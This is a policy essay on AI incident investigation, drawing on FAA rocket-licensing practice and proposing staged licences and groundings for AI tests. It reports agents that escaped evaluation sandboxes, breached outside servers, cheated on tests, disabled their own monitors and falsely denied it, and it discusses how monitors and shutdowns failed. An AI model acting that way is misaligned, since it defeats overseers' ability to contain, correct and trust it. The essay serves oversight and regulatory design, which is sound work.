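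A regulator must also be able to trust the logs. Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and finds that their readiness assumes that the company running the model cooperates. A developer could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The regulator could later detect changes without having read the logs in the meantime. The fingerprint would not reveal actions the developer never recorded.

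### Re-running an incident

SpaceX could not fly the lost ship again, so it tested the next one. An AI developer can restart the same model with the same instructions as many times as it likes, which is a big advantage over rocketry.

An exact repeat is often impossible, however. Models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs with the same starting point can diverge. Websites change, and an agent may have been responding to hundreds of other agents. The developer also has to replace any real target with an imitation, which may not behave exactly like it.

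Investigators can instead measure how often the behaviour occurs. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, then by the rule of three they need about 30,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. They can then change one condition at a time and compare the rates. Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in 20 of 1,000 runs when the task is impossible, and in two of 1,000 when it is solvable. That would be good evidence that impossible tasks contribute to the behaviour.

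OpenAI ran a comparison of this sort after the July attack. It measured how readily a model would compromise its surroundings during the same hacking test, with and without the instructions and control software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Adding them reduced the measure by a factor of more than 100, which is strong evidence that ordinary safeguards would have helped. But OpenAI added several safeguards together, so the result does not show which one had the most effect. It also does not explain how the model acquired the behaviour.

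### Whether learned behaviour has a root cause

The Hugging Face attack could be analyzed with a fault tree. The agents reached the company's servers only because they tried, a route existed, monitoring did not detect them, and staff left the tests running. Removing any one of these conditions would probably have prevented the attack, so each could lead to a root cause in the FAA's sense.

Three of the four have ordinary explanations. The route relied on unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors before testing them on the old records.

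The failure to stop the tests was organisational. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. They closed one known route to the internet, and the evaluations resumed. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, the agents found another route and started a new board. This is a clearer example than Flights 7 and 8 of a repair that dealt with only a proximate cause, because the same behaviour returned through the same service within a day.

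It is harder to explain why the agents tried at all. OpenAI identified four contributing patterns. The agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The evidence that seemingly impossible tasks played a role is fairly strong. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The evidence about training is more tentative. A training run that contributed to the model rewarded sophisticated cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to what happened later.

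A learned tendency is harder to inspect than a nut on a fuel line because it may depend on billions of numbers that training adjusted together. Ortega (2025) notes in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that researchers cannot yet reliably explain an AI system's output by examining its internal workings. The most direct way to test whether certain training tasks caused the tendency would be to train the model again without them. This would be extremely expensive for a frontier model, and a smaller model might not develop the same tendency.

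The term "root cause" is therefore useful for the safeguards and the organisation around a model. Investigators can usually show only that some condition makes the model's behaviour itself more or less likely. Rocket investigations are similar in part, since the FAA accepts probable causes and expects organisational ones. But a rocket engineer can inspect a replacement part, while a developer that retrains a model can test it and still may be unable to tell whether the tendency has gone or has only stopped appearing in the tests.

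### Incidents without a satisfying explanation

OpenAI had no general practice of publishing such incidents until September 2026. After new reports of its agents misbehaving online, it said it was "past time" to define when and how to share them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under the company's new framework. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). By 16 October, the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

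On 20 October OpenAI described two more incidents, both recent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) explains that the first agent was told not to send messages while it searched the company's workplace chat, and later took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The second agent was moving a program and removed the program's monitor so that the code would match an example, then denied having done so. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

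OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" and did not know whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Overzealousness alone would not explain the false denial, which could have been a mistake or a deception.

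Investigators could try to separate the two explanations by giving agents many coding jobs in which following the instructions literally would mean removing a component. In half the jobs the component would be a safety monitor, and in the other half something unimportant, such as a date formatter. An overzealous model should remove both about equally often, while a model that tends to evade monitoring should remove the monitor more often. A model that recognised the experiment might behave differently, so the jobs would have to look like real work. OpenAI is developing its own evaluations of whether models tend to evade monitoring.

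It can act before it knows the answer. It is already making monitoring harder for models to disable, which should help under either explanation. But if the models do tend to evade oversight, protecting one monitor may only lead them to find another weakness. An investigation report should therefore list the explanations that the investigation could not rule out, so that the regulator can weigh them when considering the next test.

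### Proposals for investigating AI incidents

The US government's most detailed guidance leaves the investigation to the developer. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices apply especially to models not yet deployed and to those with reduced safeguards. Developers should define the signs and severity of an incident in advance, rehearse their response and give outsiders a way to report problems. After an incident, they should collect and analyse evidence, and verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.

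This resembles an FAA mishap plan, except that no official has to approve the developer's plan or accept its findings. The agencies only suggest working with independent auditors. The standards are also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

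GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also proposes specifying which data developers must preserve, developing more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and having someone check that developers carry out their plans to fix failures. It argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its investigation, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research conducted a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI was not required to involve any of them.

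Ortega's proposal gives the government more power and has three phases. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case covering extreme threats. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could then investigate using the developer's documents, extensive access to the model and some access to its internal workings. Finally, it could order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

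The last power improves on the launch rules, which require corrective action only from the operator that had the mishap. If one company's agents escape through a common software package, every developer that uses the package needs to fix it. However, Ortega applies the scheme to publicly deployed models, so it would have missed the Hugging Face attack, though Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. The scheme also gives a single agency the power to investigate incidents and to order changes, so the agency would have to investigate its own decision if safeguards it had ordered later failed. In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA orders changes.

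An independent board would avoid that conflict, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has recommended creating one for significant AI incidents. The board would need a different threshold from the NTSB's. None of the OpenAI incidents described here is known to have killed or seriously injured anyone, so under a rule based on casualties the developer would have led every investigation. The board could instead take over when a model breaks into an outsider's system, or when a similar incident happens after the regulator has accepted a fix. Developers could still investigate contained failures themselves, because speed matters more in those cases and outsiders face less danger.

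The case for safe harbours in reporting also applies to investigations. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes combining these protections with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, and the same rule for an AI board would let engineers speak more openly about what went wrong. Companies that suffered damage could still use their own server logs and any evidence a court ordered the developer to produce.

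## Grounding, return to flight and permission for the next stage

A rocket can fly again before the investigation into its last failure closes, or remain grounded after it does. After a mishap, SpaceX may not launch another Starship until the FAA finds that nothing involved in the mishap affects public safety. SpaceX also needs new approval to fly in a materially different way, even if its last flight went perfectly.

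### Two ways back to flight

FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* describes two ways to end a grounding. One is closure, which requires the operator to finish its report, the FAA to accept it, and the operator to carry out the corrective actions. The other is a return-to-flight determination, which the operator can request while it is still investigating. For this, the operator must show that it has taken measures to prevent the mishap from recurring. It must also show either that the mishap did not jeopardise public safety and further flights would pose no unacceptable risk, or that it has sufficiently reduced the risks resulting from the mishap.

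The FAA considers where the vehicle went, whether it scattered unplanned debris, how well the flight safety system and the operator's safety staff performed, and whether the operator's safety analysis is still valid. It can more easily clear a rocket to fly again if the analysis allowed for the way it failed.

According to the FAA, the operator sets the pace of its own investigation and has no fixed deadline. A determination lets the next flight go ahead while investigators keep looking for causes, but it also gives the company less reason to finish the investigation.

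The FAA issued a determination clearing Flight 8 in late February 2025, about six weeks after Flight 7 broke up. Flight 8 flew on 6 March, and the agency closed the Flight 7 investigation 25 days later. Flying's *As SpaceX Continues Starship Investigation, FAA Authorizes Return to Flight* inferred that the FAA must have agreed that Flight 7 did not jeopardise safety, even though airliners were diverted. The FAA's conditions do not require that finding, because the agency could instead have decided that SpaceX had reduced the risk enough.

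Flight 8 also failed, because of an engine fault that SpaceX considers unrelated to the Flight 7 failure. Waiting for the Flight 7 investigation to close would have helped only if the extra month had revealed the engine's weakness.

The FAA used a determination again for Flight 9. Spaceflight Now's *FAA clears SpaceX to launch its 9th Starship super heavy rocket* (2025) reports that SpaceX submitted its Flight 8 report on 14 May 2025 and that the FAA authorised the launch on 22 May, while still reviewing the report. SpaceX had meanwhile run more than 100 long engine firings on the ground. During a grounding, the company can still run the tests it needs to find and fix the fault.

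### Flight 12

Flight 12, on 22 May 2026, was the first flight of a larger version of Starship. The upper stage lost an engine but reached its planned splashdown site. After the stages separated, several of the booster's engines failed to relight, and the booster hit the Gulf of Mexico at high speed. Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* (2026) reports that the FAA closed airspace in response, which put five aircraft in holding patterns and delayed six departures.

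The FAA declared a mishap on 27 May because of the booster's performance. According to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026), the agency did not state which of the nine events on its list had occurred or give the upper stage's engine failure as a reason. There were no reports of injuries or damage to public property, so SpaceX might have qualified for a determination. In the end, the FAA closed the investigation on 13 July, three days before the planned date of Flight 13.

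BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reports that the failure occurred because the upper stage's engines damaged the booster with heat as the stages separated and pushed it into an unexpected position. Wrong settings in the engine alarm system also contributed. SpaceX identified four corrective actions.

### Fifteen flights

The table counts days from each flight to the FAA's closure of the investigation or its return-to-flight determination, whichever came first. For Flights 3 and 9, it counts days to the next launch, which gives an upper limit. The date for Flight 13 is planned.

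| Flight | Date | Did the FAA find a mishap? | Days until cleared | Days until next flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 April 2023 | Yes | 140 (closure) | 212 |
| 2 | 18 November 2023 | Yes | 100 (closure) | 117 |
| 3 | 14 March 2024 | Yes | At most 84 | 84 |
| 4 | 6 June 2024 | Accounts differ | – | 129 |
| 5 | 13 October 2024 | No | – | 37 |
| 6 | 19 November 2024 | No | – | 58 |
| 7 | 16 January 2025 | Yes | About 41 (determination) | 49 |
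| 8 | 6 March 2025 | Yes | 77 (determination) | 82 |
| 9 | 27 May 2025 | Yes | At most 91 (closure) | 91 |
| 10 | 26 August 2025 | No | – | 48 |
| 11 | 13 October 2025 | No | – | 221 |
| 12 | 22 May 2026 | Yes | 52 (closure) | 55 if on schedule |
| 13 | 16 July 2026 (planned) | None reported | – | 74 if on schedule |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | None reported | – | 46 |
| 15 | 13 November 2026 | None reported | – | – |

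Spaceflight Now lists investigations after Flights 1 to 4 and 7 to 9. Five of these followed the first seven flights, a period in which Flying magazine counted only three groundings. Flight 4 is the most doubtful case, because both stages reached their splashdown sites and the FAA had agreed beforehand to several kinds of damage to the ship.

News outlets do not appear to have reported a mishap finding for Flight 14 or Flight 15 by early December 2026. The FAA must have been satisfied enough after Flight 14 to allow another launch 46 days later. Flight 14 lost engines on both stages, as Flight 12 had, but its booster completed its landing burn and its upper stage reached orbit. The Flight 15 booster came down in the Gulf instead of returning to the tower. This is not necessarily a mishap, because flight plans include backup sites and the FAA can approve the loss of a booster in advance.

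### What the intervals show

Six flights led to an investigation and have a known interval before the next launch (flights 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9). That interval ranged from 49 to 212 days, with a median of 88. For the five flights with no reported mishap and a known interval (5, 6, 10, 11 and 14), it ranged from 37 to 221 days, with a median of 48. The median interval was therefore about 40 days longer after a mishap, although there are too few flights to give that difference much weight.

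The FAA caused only part of this delay. It closed the Flight 2 investigation 10 days after SpaceX finished the second of its two reports, which together listed 17 corrective actions (FAA, 2024). SpaceX had taken 90 days to finish them, and it would have needed some of that time to redesign the rocket even without a regulator. The longest gap on the list, between Flights 11 and 12, followed a flight with no mishap. Astronomy notes that SpaceX built a new launch pad during those seven months.

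SpaceX may still need another approval after it receives clearance following a mishap. Flight 2 took place 72 days after the Flight 1 investigation closed, because SpaceX first had to complete the safety-related corrective actions and obtain a modified licence.

The intervals don't show whether the regime works. A short one could mean that the fault was simple or that the FAA did not look hard enough. SpaceX also changed the rocket between flights, so a later success cannot show that a particular investigation prevented a failure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had never evaluated how effective operator-led investigations were. The FAA had paid for independent reviews of some of them, but GAO concluded that the FAA could not be sure its process worked without a full evaluation.

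Repairing the rocket may also leave other weaknesses in place, such as late warnings to air traffic control. Astronomy cites the safety chair of the pilots' union, who said that the FAA activated the emergency airspace closure within the required six and a half minutes on only one of four Starship flights, partly because SpaceX responded slowly.

### New permission for new kinds of flight

SpaceX's first Starship licence covered one launch. The FAA modified it for Flight 2, again for that flight only. By May 2025 the agency was confident enough to allow up to 25 launches a year from Texas, but each launch still had to comply with the licence.

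eCFR's *Terms and Conditions of a Vehicle Operator License* defines when an operator must ask for a modification. It must do so before flying in a way the licence does not authorise, or when something in its application that matters for public safety is no longer accurate. The rule specifically covers changes to:

- the class of payload
- the type of vehicle
- the type or quantity of hazardous material
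- the trajectory
- the launch, reentry or landing site
- any safety-critical system, procedure or standard.

The FAA decides whether to modify a launch licence separately from whether to let a vehicle fly again after a mishap. On 15 May 2025 it approved the licence changes for Flight 9 but did not yet allow the launch, because it was still deciding whether Starship could safely return to flight. The environmental review is also separate, with its own FAA decision on additional trajectories and on returning the ship to the launch site.

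Starship's path to orbital flight shows how gradual this process can be. *Flying* reported that the licence modified in early 2025 would permit orbital launches and reentries, yet every flight until September 2026 stayed below orbit. Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight* (2026) reports that the FAA then issued the licence for the first orbital flight. The rocket had changed considerably since early 2025, so broad permission granted then would not necessarily have covered the vehicle that flew.

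SpaceX added a further step during Flight 14 itself. According to its account, reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026), the ship first entered a "passively safe" suborbital path, on which it would have come back down without another engine firing. An engine had failed on the way up, so the flight controllers checked the three engines the ship would need later before they approved the burn that put it into orbit. Similarly, an AI developer could keep an agent offline while it prepares its actions, and connect it only after checking them.

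### A staged licence for AI

A government could license test deployments in the same way, and the developer would use the results from each stage to apply for the next. In the possible version below, the first stage would also cover training in which a model uses tools, because the model acts inside a sandbox during that training too.

| Stage | What the licence authorises | Who is exposed | Evidence that opens the next stage | Event that closes this stage |
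|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained evaluation | Runs of a named model in an isolated sandbox, against practice targets | Outsiders, if containment fails | Complete logs with no outside connection, successful halt trials, and measurements of dangerous abilities | The model reaches an outside system, or a halt fails |
| Internal use | A set number of copies with listed tools and permissions | Staff, and owners of any system the tools reach | A low rate of forbidden actions over an agreed number of tasks, and monitors that catch as many as the developer stated | An agent enters an outsider's system or disables a monitor |
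| Limited outside access | Use by named customers for agreed purposes | Customers and the people they serve | Results of the trial, including every incident, and proof that the developer can withdraw the model quickly | Serious harm, or misuse that the safeguards were supposed to prevent |
| General release as a hosted service | Use by anyone, with stated safeguards | The general public | Before publishing weights: evidence that the model is safe without the developer's safeguards | Serious harm, or an ability well beyond those in the application |
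| General release of weights | Copying and use by anyone | The general public | – | None that would recall existing copies |

Closing a stage would normally return the model to the previous stage. If an agent disabled its monitor during internal use, for example, the developer could continue to study the agent in a sandbox, much as SpaceX continued its engine tests after Flight 8. If containment itself had failed, the developer would have to repair the sandbox before running the model again.

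Good results at one stage may not predict results at the next. An agent that behaves well with ten trained employees may have new opportunities to misbehave with 10,000 customers, some of whom will try to misuse it. At the start of each stage, the licence should therefore allow only a small part of the access it will eventually allow. FAA licences have expanded in this way, from one launch to 25 a year.

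### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It suspended any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It cited the attack on Hugging Face as well as Astra's abilities. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some of this work had resumed but that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was using smaller runs to observe the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. It expected the new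 monitoring to add a continuing demand for computing power, about 20% of that used by the model activity being monitored.

The second pause began on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. For those 11 days, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

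Both pauses resemble an FAA grounding in scope, because OpenAI stopped the dangerous activity and continued or later resumed safer work. The August pause also followed one of the triggers in the table, since a model had reached an outsider's systems during an evaluation. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to repair and when to restart, which amounts to issuing its own return-to-flight determination.

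The September incident tested the August repairs. The improved monitoring raised an alert well within OpenAI's 30-minute target, but the automatic shutdown failed. A regulator might have found the fault earlier by requiring trials of the whole sequence, from alert to shutdown, before allowing OpenAI to resume.

The new review sensibly places gates before staff use and before release. A licence would add a decision by an outside body at each gate, and another before limited external access. It would also specify beforehand which events send a model back. Without such a list, managers have to decide whether an incident is serious enough to stop work just when they have the most to lose by stopping.

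### What to ground

The FAA's rules apply to the type of vehicle that had the mishap, so a grounding after one Starship fails also covers the next Starship. Spaceflight Now reported launches of SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9 in June 2026, while Starship was grounded.

Grounding a single copy of an AI model would achieve very little, because every other copy has the same weights. Grounding the whole company could stop harmless work. The right scope depends on the suspected cause:

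- If the sandbox had a hole, every model that uses that kind of sandbox should stop until the developer closes it.
- If the model has a dangerous tendency, the grounding should cover all its copies and any versions made by training it further.
- If a training method may have produced the tendency, the developer should stop using that method and test other models trained with it.

Investigators often won't know which of these applies at first, so the initial grounding should be broad. The regulator could then narrow it as investigators rule out causes. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, the regulator might have stopped all hacking evaluations that relied on the same package service while letting OpenAI use unrelated models in its offices.

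OpenAI used a simpler boundary in August when it applied its strictest controls to work involving Astra or anything more capable. A boundary based on capability is easy to apply and covers models that nobody has yet seen misbehave. But it would miss a weaker model with the same fault, so it works best alongside a grounding based on cause.

### Who checks the repair

The FAA closed the first two Starship investigations on the basis of SpaceX's reports. When the company applied to fly again, the FAA required it to show that it had carried out the corrective actions. An AI regulator should likewise treat agreement on the cause of an incident and proof of the fix as separate steps, since a developer can explain an incident correctly and still fix the problem badly.

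Outsiders currently have little evidence to judge by. 刘 reports that after the August announcement, commenters asked how anyone outside OpenAI could confirm that it had finished strengthening and testing its security. Some suspected that companies might use safety as an excuse to pause a training run that was going badly. They had no evidence that OpenAI had done so, but such a pause would look much the same to outsiders as one made for safety.

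A tester independent of the developer could rerun the scenario in which the incident occurred. Suppose a model left its sandbox in 20 of 1,000 runs before the repair and in none of 1,000 afterwards. By the rule of three, the tester could be 95% confident that the new rate was below 0.3%, down from about 2%.

These figures would apply only to runs like the ones in the test. The developer might have blocked one route out of the sandbox and left others open, as OpenAI did in July when its agents found another way to the internet. The tester should therefore also try tasks and routes that the developer has not seen. Before the investigation closes, the regulator should accept a determination only if the repair would work under every explanation still being considered.

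### When rivals continue

A grounding delays SpaceX and may lose it business. Astronomy points out that delays to Starship could lead NASA to choose Blue Origin, a competitor, for a 2028 Moon landing. But a Blue Origin launch does not make Starship's faults more dangerous, so the FAA can protect the public from them without grounding SpaceX's competitors too.

In AI, the same fault may exist at several companies. 刘 reports that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during safety tests in July, and that in early August the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. If a regulator had grounded only OpenAI, part of the danger would have remained. Customers and investors might also have moved to a rival with similar problems. OpenAI was already under pressure, with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion compared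 with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic.

When a mishap reveals a weakness in a common tool or training method, a regulator could respond by requiring every licensed developer to check for it within a few days and stop the affected tests if it finds the same problem. The company that reported first would then be at less of a disadvantage. When the cause is specific to one developer, its rivals should be free to continue testing.

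A domestic grounding would not bind developers in other countries or anyone running downloaded weights. A government might conclude that a long pause at home would leave less careful companies in the lead. That risk justifies limiting groundings to what safety requires and deciding quickly. But it is a poor reason to let a model continue after it has broken into a stranger's computer, because the break-in harms the owner even if a foreign model might have done the same.

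### Frequent updates

Developers may object that they change their models too often for a regulator to approve each version. The FAA took an average of 93 days to make licensing decisions in the two years to September 2025, within the legal limit of 180 days. A developer that updated its model every week would produce another 13 versions in 93 days.

Part 450 largely avoids this problem for rockets because a single licence can cover years of launches, and only changes that matter for safety require a modification. For launches without such changes, the eCFR requires the operator to send mission details 60 days ahead and updated safety analyses 30 days ahead, unless the FAA agrees to different periods or the application already includes this information. The operator prepares the analyses using methods the FAA has already approved, and may revise them in the last 30 days only if its licence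 includes a process for doing so.

An AI licence could likewise cover a family of models and set limits on their tools, number of copies, users and scores on tests of dangerous abilities. The regulator would approve the tests once, and the developer would run them on each new version and file the results. If the tests were automated, this could take hours instead of weeks. A version that stayed within the limits could go ahead. If three of 52 weekly updates exceeded a limit, the regulator would have three modifications to review.

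Significant changes are harder to identify in a model than in a rocket. A new landing site is obvious from the flight plan, but a little further training can alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended and the approved tests do not measure. The licence should therefore treat some changes as significant whatever the test results. These include giving a model a new way to reach outside systems, weakening a monitor, or training the model on a new kind of task that rewards it for getting around obstacles. Routine updates should also go to a small share of users first.

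A model in training changes continuously, so approving each version would make no sense. The licence would have to cover the whole training run and require the developer to repeat the tests at fixed points and halt if a result exceeded the agreed limit. For a developer with no record under the scheme, the regulator could start by permitting a single run, as the FAA started by permitting a single Starship flight.

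## Whether the regulator can be independent and competent

The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation oversees commercial launches with fewer than 200 staff, and the law also requires it to promote the industry it regulates. A government that licensed AI tests would need a body able to do similar work on models that few people other than their developers understand. It would also have to protect that body from pressure by developers and politicians.

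### A small office and a growing industry

US-licensed launches and reentries rose from nine in 2012 to 124 in 2023, according to GAO. The figures below come from the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, which counts staff as full-time equivalents.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Staff | Launches and reentries | Operations per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $42.0 million | 160 | 205 | 1.3 |
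| 2026 | $39.6 million | 146 | 225 (forecast) | 1.5 |
| 2027 (requested) | $56.8 million | 181 | More than 250 (forecast) | 1.4 |

The FAA reports that operations have grown by 52.7% since 2023 while the office's staffing has stayed the same. It wants to add 70 posts to the existing 136, a 51% increase that would roughly restore the earlier ratio of staff to operations if it could fill them all. Hiring and training people will take time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the office had fewer employees than authorised posts in eight of nine recent years, partly because private companies compete for the same people. A new evaluator can need two years of training. The office is particularly short of specialists in flight safety analysis and computer system safety.

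The government expects far more launches. In July 2026 the FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026) forecast 507 operations in 2036. A national policy announced the next month anticipates more than 1,000 a year by 2030 and possibly 10,000 by 2035, according to Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2026). At the ratio of staff to operations in the 2027 request, 1,000 operations a year would need about 720 staff. The office could manage with fewer staff if most launches repeated earlier ones under existing licences.

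Companies have complained about delays for years. Science journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan describes how Varda Space Industries launched a capsule in June 2023 before it had permission to bring it back. Varda hoped to land the capsule that September but did not get a reentry licence until February 2024. Its chief executive said getting the licence took almost as long as building the spacecraft. Inversion, another reentry company, began the process about 18 months in advance and found it fairly smooth.

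By June 2025 the FAA had issued eight licences under Part 450 and refused one. Only two of the eight took longer than the 180-day limit, which does not count the consultation beforehand. The head of the industry's trade association called that consultation "an endless back-and-forth process". FAA officials blamed incomplete applications and unfamiliar vehicles.

A working group of the FAA's advisory committee gave a different explanation. It thought the office lacked the expertise to assess new ways of meeting the rules, so it asked operators for much more detail in formats it already knew. Under performance-based rules, the regulator has to understand whatever method the operator chooses. An AI regulator would have this problem from its first application, because developers have no standard methods.

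SpaceX has harshly criticised the FAA's delays, yet one of its executives told the Senate in 2023 that funding for the FAA's launch licensing office should double. An understaffed regulator is slow and easy to mislead, so companies that want quick decisions have a reason to support a better-staffed one. Congress has since authorised a fee on launches to help fund the office, though the Department of Transportation had not estimated the proceeds when it submitted the 2027 budget. SpaceX would probably pay the largest share. This need not make the office dependent on SpaceX, since the company cannot withhold a legally required fee or switch to a more lenient regulator.

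### What the FAA can check for itself

The US government had decades of experience with rockets before it licensed private launches. The FAA based its older rules for single-use rockets largely on the detailed safety standards that federal launch ranges had used to protect people nearby from failed launches. It still gets outside technical help, including debris models from the Space Force and analysis from a federally funded research centre run by the MITRE Corporation.

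The office can therefore check much of what an operator tells it. Its staff evaluate the operator's safety analysis and calculate the maximum probable loss themselves. They inspect every launch operation at the time of flight, as well as rehearsals and the installation of flight safety systems. Two FAA inspectors were in SpaceX's control room for Flight 7, according to ProPublica.

Reusable rockets were a harder case, because few established safety practices existed when the FAA first regulated them. The FAA wrote flexible rules about the process operators should follow, and later concluded that these rules were too general and unclear. AI regulators are likely to start with process rules for the same reason, and should expect to replace those rules as they learn which safeguards work.

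The government has no comparable history of building frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, argues that the science of testing them is not settled. Models soon reach top scores on benchmarks, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. The people best able to test frontier models increasingly work for private companies. Outside testers get access only when a company agrees, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement.

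Outsiders can find serious faults when they get access to unreleased models. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. METR spent a month with unreleased models at four developers. But finding one way past a safeguard is easier than confirming a developer's claim that none exists. A regulator that licensed tests would have to judge such claims and would need the legal right to inspect the model and the sandbox.

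### Independence on the record

The safety chair of the main US pilots' union told the FAA in October 2025 that its duty to both promote and regulate launches was "a direct conflict of interest". The duty to promote launches does not change the numerical limits on public risk, but it could influence decisions that depend on judgment, such as when to let a rocket fly again. Some members of Congress want to move the launch licensing office out of the FAA so that it reports directly to the Secretary of Transportation. The move would raise the office's status, but the office would keep both duties and would have to coordinate with air traffic controllers in another agency.

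The FAA has acted against its largest licensee. In 2024 it proposed $633,009 in civil penalties against SpaceX, alleging that the company had broken its licence requirements during two launches of its smaller Falcon rockets in 2023. The law allows a penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Such sums matter little to a company of SpaceX's size, and the FAA has more influence through its power to delay a flight.

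A more serious test came in 2025, when Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, led President Trump's Department of Government Efficiency, which spent months cutting budgets and firing workers across federal agencies. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's space office, accepted an offer to leave voluntarily that year. By 22 May, acting officials held the office's deputy post and all of its director-level posts. That month, the FAA approved the increase in Starship launches from Texas.

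ProPublica describes these events together but does not report that Musk or the department told the space office what to decide. SpaceX had requested the extra launches before Musk's government role began. The FAA also took stricter airspace precautions for Flight 9, which a regulator under Musk's control would have had little reason to do. The evidence therefore does not establish interference. But the launch rules did nothing to prevent the conflict of interest, and officials deciding on Starship could reasonably have worried about their jobs.

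After the upper stages of Flights 7 and 8 broke up, neither the FAA nor the Secretary of Transportation sought to suspend or revoke Starship's licence. The law permits either step when necessary to protect public health and safety. Coleman defended the risk as within legal limits. He said that before clearing Flight 8, the FAA had confirmed that Flight 7's safety-critical systems had worked, such as the one that destroys a rocket that goes off course.

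Both mishaps had already grounded Starship, so a formal suspension would have added little at first. The main disagreement was over whether flights should resume before the Flight 7 investigation closed. The pilots' union opposed this, but the FAA allowed it under a practice that, according to ProPublica, dates from Trump's first term, well before Musk joined the government. The decision is therefore weak evidence of favouritism. However, outsiders cannot properly check Coleman's defence without SpaceX's debris estimates, which have not been released.

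### The proposal to set aside 13 laws

In August 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which directed the Department of Transportation to streamline its space rules. The order included an instruction to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launches, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches* (2026). In July 2026 the FAA proposed to remove 13 federal laws from the licensing process, relying on the Transportation Secretary's power to drop unneeded legal requirements from a licence.

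Adams and Reese's *All Systems Go* explains that the change would cover launch and reentry licences, experimental permits and licences for spaceports. The best-known of the 13 laws is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a decision's environmental effects before making it. The others protect endangered species, marine mammals, air, water, coasts and historic places, among other things. The proposal would not change the limits on expected casualties or the rules on flight safety systems.

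The FAA argues that applicants waste time and money on studies for several agencies whose reviews overlap. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), the industry's trade association, adds that environmental review is often the slowest part of licensing and that some of the agencies involved know little about rockets. By 2023 the FAA had completed 22 environmental reviews of commercial space projects. All of them found that the effects were insignificant or that protective measures could make them so, and 19 drew on earlier reviews. If another review of a similar launch will almost certainly reach the same conclusion, it causes delay for little benefit. Without that review, operators would still have to comply with laws such as the Clean Air Act, which apply outside the licensing process.

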